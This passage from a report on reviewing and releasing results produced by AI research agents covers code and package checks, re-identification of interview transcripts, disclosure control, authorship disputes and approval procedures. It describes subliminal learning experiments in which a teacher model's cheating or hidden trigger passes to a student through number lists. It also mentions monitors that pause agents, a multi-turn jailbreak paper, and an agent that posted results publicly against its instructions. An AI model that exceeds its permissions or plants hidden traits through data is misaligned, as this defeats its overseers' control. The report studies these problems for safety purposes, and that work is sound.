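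Automatic scans miss many flaws. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a test in which a scanner found the expected weakness in 18.46% of samples, while people found it in 73.84%. A person should at least read the parts of the code that handle passwords, files and input from strangers.

Most programs also depend on packages that other people wrote. Churilov asked five models nearly 40,000 programming questions each, and between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all five.

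Checking that a package exists is not enough, because an attacker may have created it. At least 23 of the package names the models suggested had previously hosted malware. An agent that runs its own code will notice a missing package, but it may install a malicious one without noticing. The reviewer should check each name against the real project's documentation, pin the exact version and install the package on an isolated machine.

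Publishing the list had no visible effect. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, whether or not they were on the list. The study was too small to detect anything but a large increase, so this is weak evidence that such leaks are harmless.

The clean re-run should come last and use the final version of the files, because removing a password or replacing a package can break a working program.

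### Personal data and the terms of its sources

People in a dataset can still be identified after their names are removed. In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews that an AI tool had conducted with professionals, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work. An AI agent with web search identified the publication in six of those 24. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were single-author theses, which revealed exactly who the interviewee was.

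*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a later attack on all 1,250 transcripts. For 53 of them, the attack produced verifiable evidence pointing to one person or a small group.

Li told Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interview script for the general workforce included a promise that nothing participants shared would be personally attributed to them. Reviewers should therefore read what participants were told as well as the consent form.

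They can also try Li's attack before release. If it succeeds, the data is not anonymous. Even if it fails, the data may become identifiable later, for example when an interviewee publishes the project they described.

Data suppliers may also have set conditions. A hospital might let researchers analyse its records but not share them. If an agent combines 20 sources, the release has to satisfy all 20 sets of terms. If one source forbids redistribution, the publishing organisation may be able to release code that lets people with their own access rebuild the dataset. Some biological data needs limited access even if it describes no identifiable person.

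### How secure data centres check results

Centres that hold confidential records often let researchers analyse the data inside a secure system and take out only the results that staff have checked. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, describe the framework that many of them use, called the Five Safes:

- **Safe data:** the centre removes or replaces identifying details and supplies only what the project needs.
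- **Safe projects:** the centre approves each project and its use of the data.
- **Safe people:** researchers have training and permission.
- **Safe settings:** data can enter or leave only through approved channels.
- **Safe outputs:** staff check that the results do not reveal confidential information.

Results about small groups can reveal information about the people in them. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* sets the rules for one British centre, which rejects any table, chart or text containing a count below 10, including zero. A zero can also reveal information. If a table shows that nobody in a village earns more than 30,000, readers learn that everyone there earns 30,000 or less.

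Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, explains that some centres treat the minimum as a hard limit and others as a starting point for discussion. The second approach requires researchers and staff who understand the risks, but it allows harmless exceptions, such as a table that reports zero cases of cancer in an organ among people born without that organ.

A minimum count does not protect people when someone can compare two results. Suppose one table gives the mean pay of 11 people as 50,000, and another gives the mean pay of 10 of them as 49,000. Both groups meet a minimum of 10, but their total pay is 550,000 and 490,000, so the eleventh person earns 60,000.

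If an agent drops one unusual record and reports the average with and without it, anyone can calculate the dropped value. Statisticians call this differencing, and an agent could cause it by following good scientific practice.

Rounding makes the calculation less precise. If both averages were rounded to the nearest thousand, a reader could only work out that the eleventh person earned between about 49,500 and 70,500. ONS, the UK's statistics office, describes two ways to protect counts. One hides counts below ten and rounds the others to the nearest five, so the groups of 11 and 10 would both appear as 10. The other makes small, controlled changes to the counts.

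Preen and colleagues developed SACRO, a free toolkit that automates some of these checks. A researcher puts "acro" before a familiar command, and the software produces the table and marks it as passing, failing or needing review. It can hide or round small numbers, and it shows staff the reasons for each warning. Staff still make the final decision, and a pass does not certify that a result is safe.

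SACRO does not compare tables, so it would miss the pay example. Staff have to compare new results with earlier releases themselves, which is harder when an agent produces hundreds of tables from slightly different groups.

A centre could run an agent inside its secure system and check everything that leaves. The checks must cover the logs, because an agent may print whole patient records while debugging its code, and any model trained on the data, because models can memorise records.

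### Test questions and synthetic records

If a dataset includes test questions, developers may later train models on them, and those models could then score well because they have memorized the answers. Churilov reused questions released in January 2025 and warns that the 2026 models may have been trained on them, which would make their error rates look too low. Publishers can keep some questions private. They can also put a distinctive phrase in the released files so that developers who search for it can exclude those files from training.

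Training data can also contaminate the finding. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a correction to the results of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that made inorganic compounds. The correction removed one compound that had leaked from the training data and withdrew the claim that the others were new to science.

Synthetic records are useful for testing software, but they mislead readers who take them for observations. Luo and colleagues found agents making up easier datasets without disclosing it. Each record should therefore be labeled as measured, generated by a model, or estimated by a program to fill a gap.

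Software can check that every record has a label, but not whether the label is correct. A person should pick records at random and trace them back to the original instrument file or questionnaire. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues add that some instruments now discard data before storing it. The documentation should describe what they discarded and why, because nobody can recover that data later.

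### Harmless-looking data from AI models

Data can pass every check described so far and still give a model an unwanted trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the "teacher", to love a particular animal.
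2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They train a "student", another copy of the original model, on the remaining answers without showing it the instruction.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

In one test, Nief and colleagues used 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

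More worrying traits can spread too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on the teacher's number lists, the student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. In another test, the teacher cheated at computer chess, and its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

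Both of those students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible next words or numbers, which a published text file would not normally include. But ordinary text was enough in a third test, where the teacher was good at counting letters. Training on its answers to unrelated questions raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models built from the same original model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the transfer failed because different models represent the same idea differently internally.

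A shared base model now looks less essential for subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though this transfer was usually much weaker when the student learned only from number lists. In one family of models, 97% of students with the same base as their teacher showed a stronger preference than every comparison student, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and order of training data differed, only 19% did, and their median rise was 0.8 points. Most of the detailed tests used small models and simple preferences.

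The effect can also be fragile. When Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction used in training, the student's preference for wolves largely disappeared. They also found no effect when they retrained the whole model instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues did find one in a small model.

Although not all model-generated data is dangerous, these results mean that a reviewer cannot clear it just by reading or filtering it, and has to know which model produced it. Data from a model deliberately trained to deceive should not go into a general-purpose dataset, even if the data contains only numbers. Blank and colleagues found the same mechanism in code and paraphrased text, so the warning applies to those too.

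For a large release, the organisation could train one copy of the base model on the dataset and another on similar data from an unaltered model, then compare how the two copies behave. A difference would be a reason to stop the release, but finding none would give only limited reassurance, because testers might not think to test for the trait that had spread.

### What to automate and what to record

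Software can do much of the searching and counting, but people still have to make the decisions in the last column.

| Check | Work for software | Decision for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | Search files, logs and history | Whether an unusual string is a secret |
| Copied code | Find matches and list licences | Whether the licences permit release |
| Security | Scan the code and run test attacks | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
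| Packages | Check names, versions and malware reports | Whether each package is the intended one |
| Stated result | Re-run the code and compare numbers | Whether a difference changes the conclusion |
| Personal data | Find small groups and attempt identification | Whether release matches what participants agreed to |
| Source terms | List every source | Whether the terms allow redistribution |
| Test questions | Search for overlap with known tests | Which questions to keep private |
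| Synthetic records | Find missing labels | Whether sampled records have a real origin |
| Model-generated data | Compare trained models | Whether the source model is suitable |

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend that a provenance record include the plan, tool calls, data and model versions, settings, computing environment and human approvals. A release record should link to the provenance record and add what happened before the files went out:

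- a list of the released files, with a digital fingerprint for each that changes if the file changes
- the source, licence and consent terms for all code and data
- which records a model generated, the model's base, and any instructions or training that changed its behaviour
- the result of each check, including failures, repairs and exceptions
- the names of the people who made the decisions, with dates and reasons
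- anything withheld, and how someone can request access
- a contact for reporting problems, and a plan for correcting or withdrawing files.

The organisation may need to keep part of this record private, because publishing exactly which interview someone identified would help others identify it too.

After the upload, someone should download the public copy and compare it with the approved list of files. That check could have exposed the mistake in Churilov's repository on the first day.

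## Who is named as author, who gets credit and who answers for errors?

Readers learn from the name on a paper who deserves credit, who is responsible for errors, and whom to contact about a correction. When an AI research agent did the work, these may not all be the same person. The agent may have found the result, an employee may have approved its release without understanding the result, and the central idea may have come from an outsider whom the paper doesn't mention.

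### What journals and conferences require

In early 2023, after several papers had listed ChatGPT as an author, editors began to forbid the practice. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, took the same position that February, reasoning that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

ICMJE, a committee of medical journal editors whose recommendations many journals follow, reached the same conclusion that May. Its recommendations set four conditions, and an author must meet all of them:

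1. contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to the data and their interpretation
2. draft the paper or revise it critically
3. approve the final version
4. agree to answer for the work, including any later questions about its accuracy or integrity.

An agent could arguably meet the first two conditions, but it cannot meet the fourth, because nobody can discipline it or expect it to correct a mistake, and its developer may have retired the model by the time someone raises a question.

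ICMJE (2026) gave AI a separate section in January, with guidance for authors, reviewers and editors. According to Journal Metrics, a website about academic publishing, authors must disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper, and disclosing it only in the cover letter is not enough.

arXiv and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, do not accept AI authors either. The four bodies differ in what they ask authors to disclose and in what happens to those who break the rules.

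| Body | Date of the rule | What authors disclose | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPE | February 2023 | Which tool they used and how, in the methods section | Left to each journal |
| ICMJE | January 2026 | Use of AI, in the cover letter and the paper | Left to each journal |
| arXiv | January 2023, with the penalty announced in May 2026 | Significant use, following the customs of the field | A one-year ban if the paper proves that nobody checked the AI's output |
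| ICLR | August 2025 | Any use of a language model | Possible rejection without review |

These penalties fall mostly on careless authors. An invented reference proves that nobody checked it, but a careful author who hides an agent's work leaves little evidence.

The organisers of Agents4Science, by contrast, required an AI system as first author. Ordinary authorship rules give researchers a reason to play down what AI did, and the organisers wanted to study work done by AI openly. Authors had to state on a checklist how much people and AI had each contributed to the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing.

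This made the credit more accurate but did not make the AI systems answerable for anything. People still submitted the papers and caught some of the models' mistakes. Other conferences could adopt the checklist without listing an AI as an author.

### Two papers by agents

In early 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR as a test of peer review. The conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers had agreed beforehand. The reviewers knew that AI had written some of the 43 submissions, but not which ones.

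One of the three papers scored well enough for acceptance. Sakana withdrew it, as agreed from the start, because researchers had not yet decided whether such papers belong in the scientific record. The company said that none of the three met its own standard for the main conference, and it found errors in their citations. Workshops accept a larger share of papers than the main conference, and Sakana's staff had picked the three from a larger number, so the result doesn't show that the system's typical paper would pass.

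Another company, Intology, had a paper accepted for the main conference of ACL 2025, a leading meeting on language technology. Intology credited most of the work to its agent, Zochi, and said that people had checked the results and otherwise helped only with tasks such as figures and formatting. The published paper lists people as its authors, as the rules require, so a reader could not tell from the names alone that an agent had done most of the research.

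The paper describes a way to get around language models' safeguards over several turns of conversation, so it needed a check for hazards as well as authorship.

Intology had also sent Zochi's papers to ICLR workshops earlier in 2025, without telling the organisers that an AI had produced them. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, objected that such companies were using reviewers as unpaid evaluators without their consent. His complaint is fair, because reviewers volunteer to help colleagues and companies gain publicity from their reviews. Sakana's arrangement avoided most of this problem, and other companies could easily copy it.

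### Signing a proof that nobody has followed

If no human has understood an agent's proof, somebody can still sign it, but it is less clear what the signature is worth.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026, holds human authors alone responsible for correct arguments and for complete and accurate citations, whatever tools they used. It also reserves credit for people. It says authors should actively look for the sources behind a result and admit in the paper if they cannot attribute it satisfactorily. The declaration grew out of a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

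The declaration gives readers somebody to hold responsible, but that person may be unable to find or fix a mistake. It does not require people to understand a machine's proof before they sign, though it suggests that mathematical organisations might require them to describe the proof's central arguments. That would be a much better test of understanding than a signature.

Without such a test, signing can become a formality. A company could name one employee as the responsible author of 700 papers. Nobody would expect that employee to have read them all, so an error would do their reputation little damage, and fear of embarrassment would no longer encourage care.

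An agent's proof may contain no part that anybody understands. A defender of the rule could reply that scientists already sign papers they do not fully understand. A 2015 measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, had more than 5,000 authors, and none of them could have checked everything. But somebody understood each part of that work, and ICMJE expects authors to know which colleague is responsible for which part.

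A person who has not followed a proof can still take responsibility for the decision to publish it. They can confirm what the theorem claims, which checks it passed, and whether the records are complete. They cannot vouch for the argument unless an expert or a formal check supports it. An organisation could make this clear by replacing the usual list of authors with three separate entries:

- **Credit:** the people whose ideas, data or work contributed to the result, including outsiders, and a description of what the model did.
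- **Responsibility:** the person who approved the release, with a note of what they checked themselves and what they did not understand.
- **Corrections:** an address that somebody will still read after that person has left, and the name of the office that can change or withdraw the paper.

A company can give up academic credit for its models' findings and still answer for errors in them. In October 2026 OpenAI said it was not seeking academic credit for its models' discoveries, according to Veja's *Entenda anúncio da OpenAI, criadora do ChatGPT*. OpenAI was still the only organisation that could correct the files in its repository, and the withdrawals earlier that month showed it could do so within a day.

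### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year on equations for fluid flow. They extended a method that the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. In that method, an outside force drives a fluid until its motion breaks down. By mid-August 2026 they had a proof of this breakdown under a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). They used several AI models and put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster describes the project as a personal collaboration, independent of both employers.

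OpenAI gives its side in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a $1 million prize. They decided to try a new internal model on all the problems still open. For Navier–Stokes, they gave different groups of agents different versions of the official question, some with an outside force and some without. On 5 September, one group produced a proof for a version with a force. OpenAI later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

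Buckmaster spoke to Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, on 6 September. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster posted the pair's results, with a statement about the calls, at 11:58 p.m. the next day. OpenAI published its own proof on 8 September.

The angriest exchange was about authorship. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck replies that he never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says they had discussed making Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work.

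The two accounts are closer than they first appear. Buckmaster also describes an offer to write up OpenAI's result alone, so the request may have concerned only that paper. The offer was still strange, because Buckmaster had not seen the proof and Bubeck had already promised the pair, in a message to Alpöge, "all the academic accolades" for it. A clear rewrite would have earned them credit for the explanation, but OpenAI could not give them credit for discovering a proof they had not found.

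Buckmaster also says Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career by going public, which he took as a threat. Bubeck apologised for the remark. He said he had made it after Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he withdrew it immediately. The Next Web could not verify either man's account of the private calls.

Bubeck and Buckmaster also disagree about how much people helped the model. Bubeck's first message described "very little human input", but Buckmaster says he learned during the calls that a whole team had worked on the problem. OpenAI's published account partly supports Buckmaster. According to that account, staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes after an early success with the Euler equations, and used Codex to pass the most useful insights from one group of agents to another. Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid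 dynamics, so they could not have contributed much mathematics. Both accounts can be true, because people can direct a search well without understanding the details.

The most serious question is whether the model benefited from the pair's private drafts. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them and got no answer. He has not accused anyone of copying, but he found it suspicious that OpenAI had also used an outside force, an approach he believed almost nobody else was pursuing.

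OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly, and that its agents solved the Euler problem without an outside force. The company considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule it out.

That admission leaves the question open. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* reports that OpenAI trains on the content of individual accounts unless the user opts out, but does not train on business accounts by default. The Next Web therefore asks which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on their data, and whether OpenAI will release the agents' logs.

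The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argues that a company would not usually offer to recognise the pair's priority if it thought the complaint was baseless. The offer is weak evidence of what the company thought of the complaint, because Bubeck made it before Buckmaster had complained in public.

OpenAI did not initially credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose earlier work helped the agents find the solution, and added them only afterwards, according to Público's *OpenAI rectifica y cita las contribuciones de dos matemáticos españoles* (2026). Buckmaster had named both men in his own announcement and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

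### The enzyme dispute

The second dispute began two weeks later, on 23 September, when Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), announcing the first result from its biology laboratory. CRISPR, a natural defence system in bacteria, is the basis of a widely used gene-editing method. Anthropic wrote that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

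Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed short repeated pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for a known enzyme and an unknown protein. People then did the laboratory experiments. Anthropic named the system ART and posted a preprint, although nobody yet knows what ART does.

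Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group has studied these enzymes for four years. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026), first published by The New York Times, reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the group's work.

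The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* gives more detail on Mestre's case. He says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. The group had analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says the AI found for itself. Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them.

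Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. It said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. It had acknowledged from the start that other researchers had already identified the enzyme. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system, including the repeats and the additional protein.

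Mestre's group may have known about the system for years without publishing it. If so, both sides could be right about who came first, since the first person to know something is often not the first to publish it.

Whether Claude worked independently is a separate question. The shared data make coincidence more plausible, because two groups examining the same records may notice the same pattern. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also said that a Stanford University team had independently described a similar but distinct system. But Mestre did give Claude his drafts. Since 2025, Anthropic's terms for individual accounts have let the company train on conversations with the user's permission, so a statement about Mestre's account and settings would be more informative than a general denial.

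### What a reviewer could have checked

A search of the published literature could have prevented the omission of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. AGMAI later recommended such a search even when a model finds an idea by itself. For the enzyme, a reviewer could also have asked the researchers who had already published on it what they were working on. They might have mentioned the Copenhagen group, whose unpublished manuscript no search would have found.

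A reviewer also needs to know whether private material reached the agents. Besides the prompts and data, the provenance record should include anything the staff had heard about other people's progress. The Navier–Stokes rumour, which OpenAI did disclose, belongs in the record because it gave the company a reason to think that a famous problem was within reach.

Training data are harder to check, because an agent's log does not show what the model learned beforehand. If an outside researcher worries that the company trained the model on their drafts, the company could ask for permission to search its training data for distinctive phrases from those drafts. A match would be strong evidence that the company had used the drafts, but finding no match would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because de-identification or rewriting may have changed the text. If the company can't tell, it should say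 so when it publishes the result.

Finally, the reviewer should confirm that every author has read and approved the final paper, and that anybody whose unpublished data or drafts the project used has consented. The reviewer should also confirm whom each person represents. Buckmaster had told OpenAI that his work with Alpöge was personal, while Bubeck says that Alpöge's posts on X suggested that Anthropic was at least partly behind it. A short written statement from Alpöge and his employer could have settled this before anyone discussed authorship.

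All of this takes time, and nobody took that time in September. OpenAI published two days after the calls. Buckmaster and Alpöge released papers that Buckmaster was unhappy with, and he apologised that the Euler paper read like unedited AI output. He would have preferred to spend weeks making the proofs readable, and blamed outside pressure for the rush. The results were urgent only to the people competing for priority. A rival who learns of overlapping work could propose a common release date several weeks away and ask a mathematician both sides trust to hold the manuscripts until then.

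The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, quoted in The Week's *Proof*, shares Bryna Kra's fear that mathematicians will become more secretive about early work. Mestre is already reacting by winding down the projects he ran with Claude and moving to other companies' models.

### Copyright and patents

US law also requires a human author or inventor, but for different reasons from the journals. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not by itself make someone the author of the output.

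People can still hold copyright in what they add to an agent's paper, such as a rewritten explanation or a creative arrangement of the material. If they add nothing, other people can probably copy the text freely in the United States. Either way, anyone can use the theorem or experimental result, because copyright does not protect facts and ideas. Researchers still have a scientific duty to cite where an idea came from.

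Thaler also lost on patents in 2022, when another appeals court held that an inventor must be a human being. The US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its guidance on AI in November 2025, and now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. An invention can be patented only if a person conceived it, which means having formed a definite and complete idea of it.

Publicity about an agent's independence can therefore weaken its owner's case for a patent. If Anthropic sought a patent on a use of ART, a challenger could quote the company's statement that its scientists gave only high-level direction. Anthropic could answer that its scientists conceived the particular use later, but it would need dated records to prove it.

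Inventors in the United States have a year after publishing to apply for a patent, but in many other countries publication can immediately rule one out. Before the paper is published, the releasing authority should therefore ask who conceived the invention and whether anyone intends to patent it.

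## Who should approve a release, and how is the decision enforced?

After reviewers check a finding for errors, hazards, private data and missing credit, someone has to decide whether to release it. Neither the US government's main order on AI-run science nor OpenAI's fullest account of how it supervises its long-running agents specifies who that should be.

### What the published rules cover

OpenAI chose which of its October manuscripts to publish, and AGMAI could only advise. Reports, including one in International Business Times Australia, attribute the choice to the company rather than to a named person or office.

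OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the safeguards the company added for agents that work for hours or days. A monitor follows the whole sequence of an agent's actions and can pause the session. The user then reviews what happened and may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. However, the post doesn't specify who approves publication of the agent's results. The user knows the work best but also wants the result, so they shouldn't be the only person who decides.

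Human approval of some kind is common. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a study of agents in commercial and other practical use, in which people still had to evaluate the output of most agents. The study covered agents in general, so it provides little evidence about who approves research.

The largest public programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025 with an executive order printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). It tells the Department of Energy to build a computing platform on which AI agents will test hypotheses, automate research and help run robotic laboratories. Three of its provisions affect what happens to the results:

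- The Secretary of Energy must set clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation, including for "innovations arising from AI-directed experiments".
- Outside collaborators must follow rules on classified information, privacy and exports when they use the programme's data, models and computers.
- The Secretary must report to the President every year on the programme's results, including its publications.

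The order does not specify who approves the release of a finding. Existing rules at the national laboratories presumably still apply, since officials must carry out the order consistently with the law. But a company and a national laboratory that share an agent could agree on who owns its discovery and still disagree about whether to publish it, because trade-secret protection gives an owner a reason not to.

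LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, points out that the order can assign duties but cannot create new legal authority or funding, and also sees a chance to modernise oversight of dual-use research. The Department of Energy could start by requiring every project on the platform to name a releasing authority before its agents begin work.

### Four possible approvers

An organisation can give the decision to the project lead, a central office, a standing committee or an outside panel.

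| | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Project lead** | Hours or days | Deep in the subject, often thin on hazards | Low | Clear, if the lead has read the work |
| **Central office** | Days or weeks | Good on rules, thin on most subjects | Separate from the project, not from the employer | Clear, if one official signs |
| **Standing committee** | Weeks or months | Broad | Depends on who appoints it | Spread across the members |
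| **Outside panel** | Weeks or months | As good as the people it can recruit | High, if the company cannot dismiss it | Mostly stays with the company |

The project lead can approve a release fastest but is also the person most likely to believe the result. When Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Their agreement was not an independent check, because they all wanted the news to be true. Someone outside the team might have asked Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of problems, what he meant by "open".

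A central office has less to gain from any one result. It also sees every request, so it can treat similar findings alike and notice when two of them are dangerous together. Its weakness is expertise, since an official who knows nothing about operator algebras has to rely on reviewers. An office that is blamed for bad releases but gets no credit for good ones will also tend to refuse requests.

A committee can bring a biologist, a security engineer and a lawyer together on a hard case, but it cannot handle a large volume of papers. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) mentions a system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, or about 316 in a 30-day month. A committee that met for four hours a month and spent 15 minutes on each paper would review 16 of them, about 5%. Part of a paper, such as the appendix, can also go unread because each member assumes that another has read it.

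An outside panel is best placed to refuse a release that the company badly wants, but only if the company has given it that power. The five physicists who handled OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof had real control over when the public saw it, but not over OpenAI's decision to announce it first. A panel's independence also has to be arranged. Hairer says that the Institute for Advanced Study, not an AI company, supplies AGMAI's legal, technical and press support. Unpaid experts can review one large release, but probably not one every week. If a panel approves a faulty paper, the company still has to correct it.

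For most findings, a named official in a central office should decide on release, relying on reports from specialists. A committee should decide cases where those specialists see a serious hazard or disagree about one. Involving outsiders is worth the delay when the company has a strong interest in the answer, such as when a finding would embarrass it or help it sell a product.

### Could an AI reviewer give the final approval?

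Supporters of automatic approval can argue that an expert's time soon costs more than the finding did. Kong and colleagues cite a system that writes a complete paper for about $15. OpenAI estimated, in a statement quoted by thezvi, that finding all ten of its August 2026 results would cost about $2,000 in computing at its public prices. Those results also came with Lean proofs, and no human referee could offer the same assurance about nearly 250 pages. A person who has to approve 700 papers will also sign many without reading them, so a machine with a measured error rate may be safer than a reviewer whose error rate is unknown.

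A rough calculation supports skipping human review for results that matter little. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 findings are faulty, and that a person who spends an hour on each finding would catch half of the faulty ones. The review would take 1,000 hours and stop ten errors, or 100 hours per error. If a typical error would waste less than 100 hours of other people's time, the review takes more time than it saves.

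The case against starts with one of those same ten results, which improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can pack together in spaces of a thousand or more dimensions. Its central argument had first appeared in a 2016 paper, and one of that paper's authors told Scientific American that OpenAI had effectively plagiarised his research. The Lean check could not have caught the overlap. A model that searched the literature might have found the earlier paper, but Kong and colleagues report that AI-written reviews can be too lenient and can be manipulated. An agent that works towards approval may also learn what the reviewer tends to approve.

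Whoever approves a release also decides what consequences other people should have to deal with. A reviewer that has nothing to lose can estimate the harm, but nobody can hold it accountable afterwards for its decision.

Under both arguments, a person could still approve a narrow class of findings in advance. One example is the certified lower bounds that the Purdue agents computed for a set of benchmark problems. The subject is harmless, every entry has the same form, and correcting one takes almost no effort. A named person could inspect the checking program, approve the format and let software publish each new bound that passes. That person would be responsible for every entry, read a random sample each week and stop the process at the first serious fault. The inspection matters because the Purdue agents' checking program at first accepted steps it should have rejected.

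Whether people call this machine approval or human approval with an automatic test, it should not cover announcements, biology, security, model training or data about people.

### A workable procedure

The procedure below is a synthesis of practices from earlier sections. It is a proposal, not the rules of any one organisation.

1. **The agent drafts.** It assembles the paper, the files and the provenance record, and adds a page that states the claim and lists every check the finding failed. It does not choose its reviewers. Once the draft is complete, software freezes it and calculates a digital fingerprint.
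2. **A technical reviewer reports** on whether the finding is correct, whether it credits others, and whether the code and data are fit to release.
3. **A hazard reviewer reports separately** on what other people could do with the finding. Neither reviewer sees the other's report before finishing their own. Otherwise an exciting result might make the hazard reviewer more lenient.
4. **A named person decides.** This person did not work on the project. They can release the finding, require changes, limit who receives it, delay it until a set date or refuse. They cannot overrule a serious objection from the hazard reviewer alone. The committee decides those cases.
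5. **Silence never counts as consent.** If the named person misses the deadline, the request goes to a deputy, and then to a list that the head of research sees every week. The finding stays inside in the meantime.
6. **A refusal comes with a reason.** The permitted reasons are error, hazard, private data or another legal restriction, and missing credit. Any employee can appeal within 30 days to somebody who took no part in the decision.
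7. **Corrections have an owner.** The public page gives an address for reporting problems, and one person has the job of answering it. That person can withdraw a finding at once, without anyone else's approval.

Releasing a finding takes three people, but one person can withdraw it, because a day's unnecessary withdrawal usually does much less harm than a day's unnecessary exposure. OpenAI promises to record corrections as new versions and keep the earlier versions public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That suits a mathematical proof, since readers can see what changed. But a leaked medical record would stay public under that rule, so the owner also needs the power to take down old versions.

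When the named person requires changes, somebody has to compare the new draft with the old one. Kong and colleagues warn that replies to reviewers can promise revisions that never appear, and an agent can write a convincing reply in seconds.

Because appeals will probably be rare, an outsider could read a random sample of the refusals each year and look for findings the organisation suppressed.

Approval takes time even when nothing is wrong. If the technical reviewer spent 20 minutes on a simple finding, the hazard reviewer 10 and the named person 5, a batch of 722 simple findings would take about 421 hours, or more than ten weeks of one person's work. Difficult findings would take far longer. An organisation that can't spare the time should release fewer findings or run fewer agents.

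### Keeping the agent from publishing by itself

A rule does not enforce a release decision if the agent can break it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had posted results publicly on GitHub, although its instructions were to share them only internally.

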